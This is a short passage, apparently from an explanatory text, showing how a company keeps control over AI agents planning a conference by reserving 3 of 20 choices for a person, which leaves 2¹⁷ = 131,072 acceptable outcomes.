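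The company can keep more control by deciding in advance which choices the agent must bring back to a person. If 3 of the 20 choices matter to it, the three decisions leave

2¹⁷ = 131,072

possible conferences, which differ only in ways that the company has decided not to care about. Three questions take a few minutes to answer, however many emails the agents send in the meantime.
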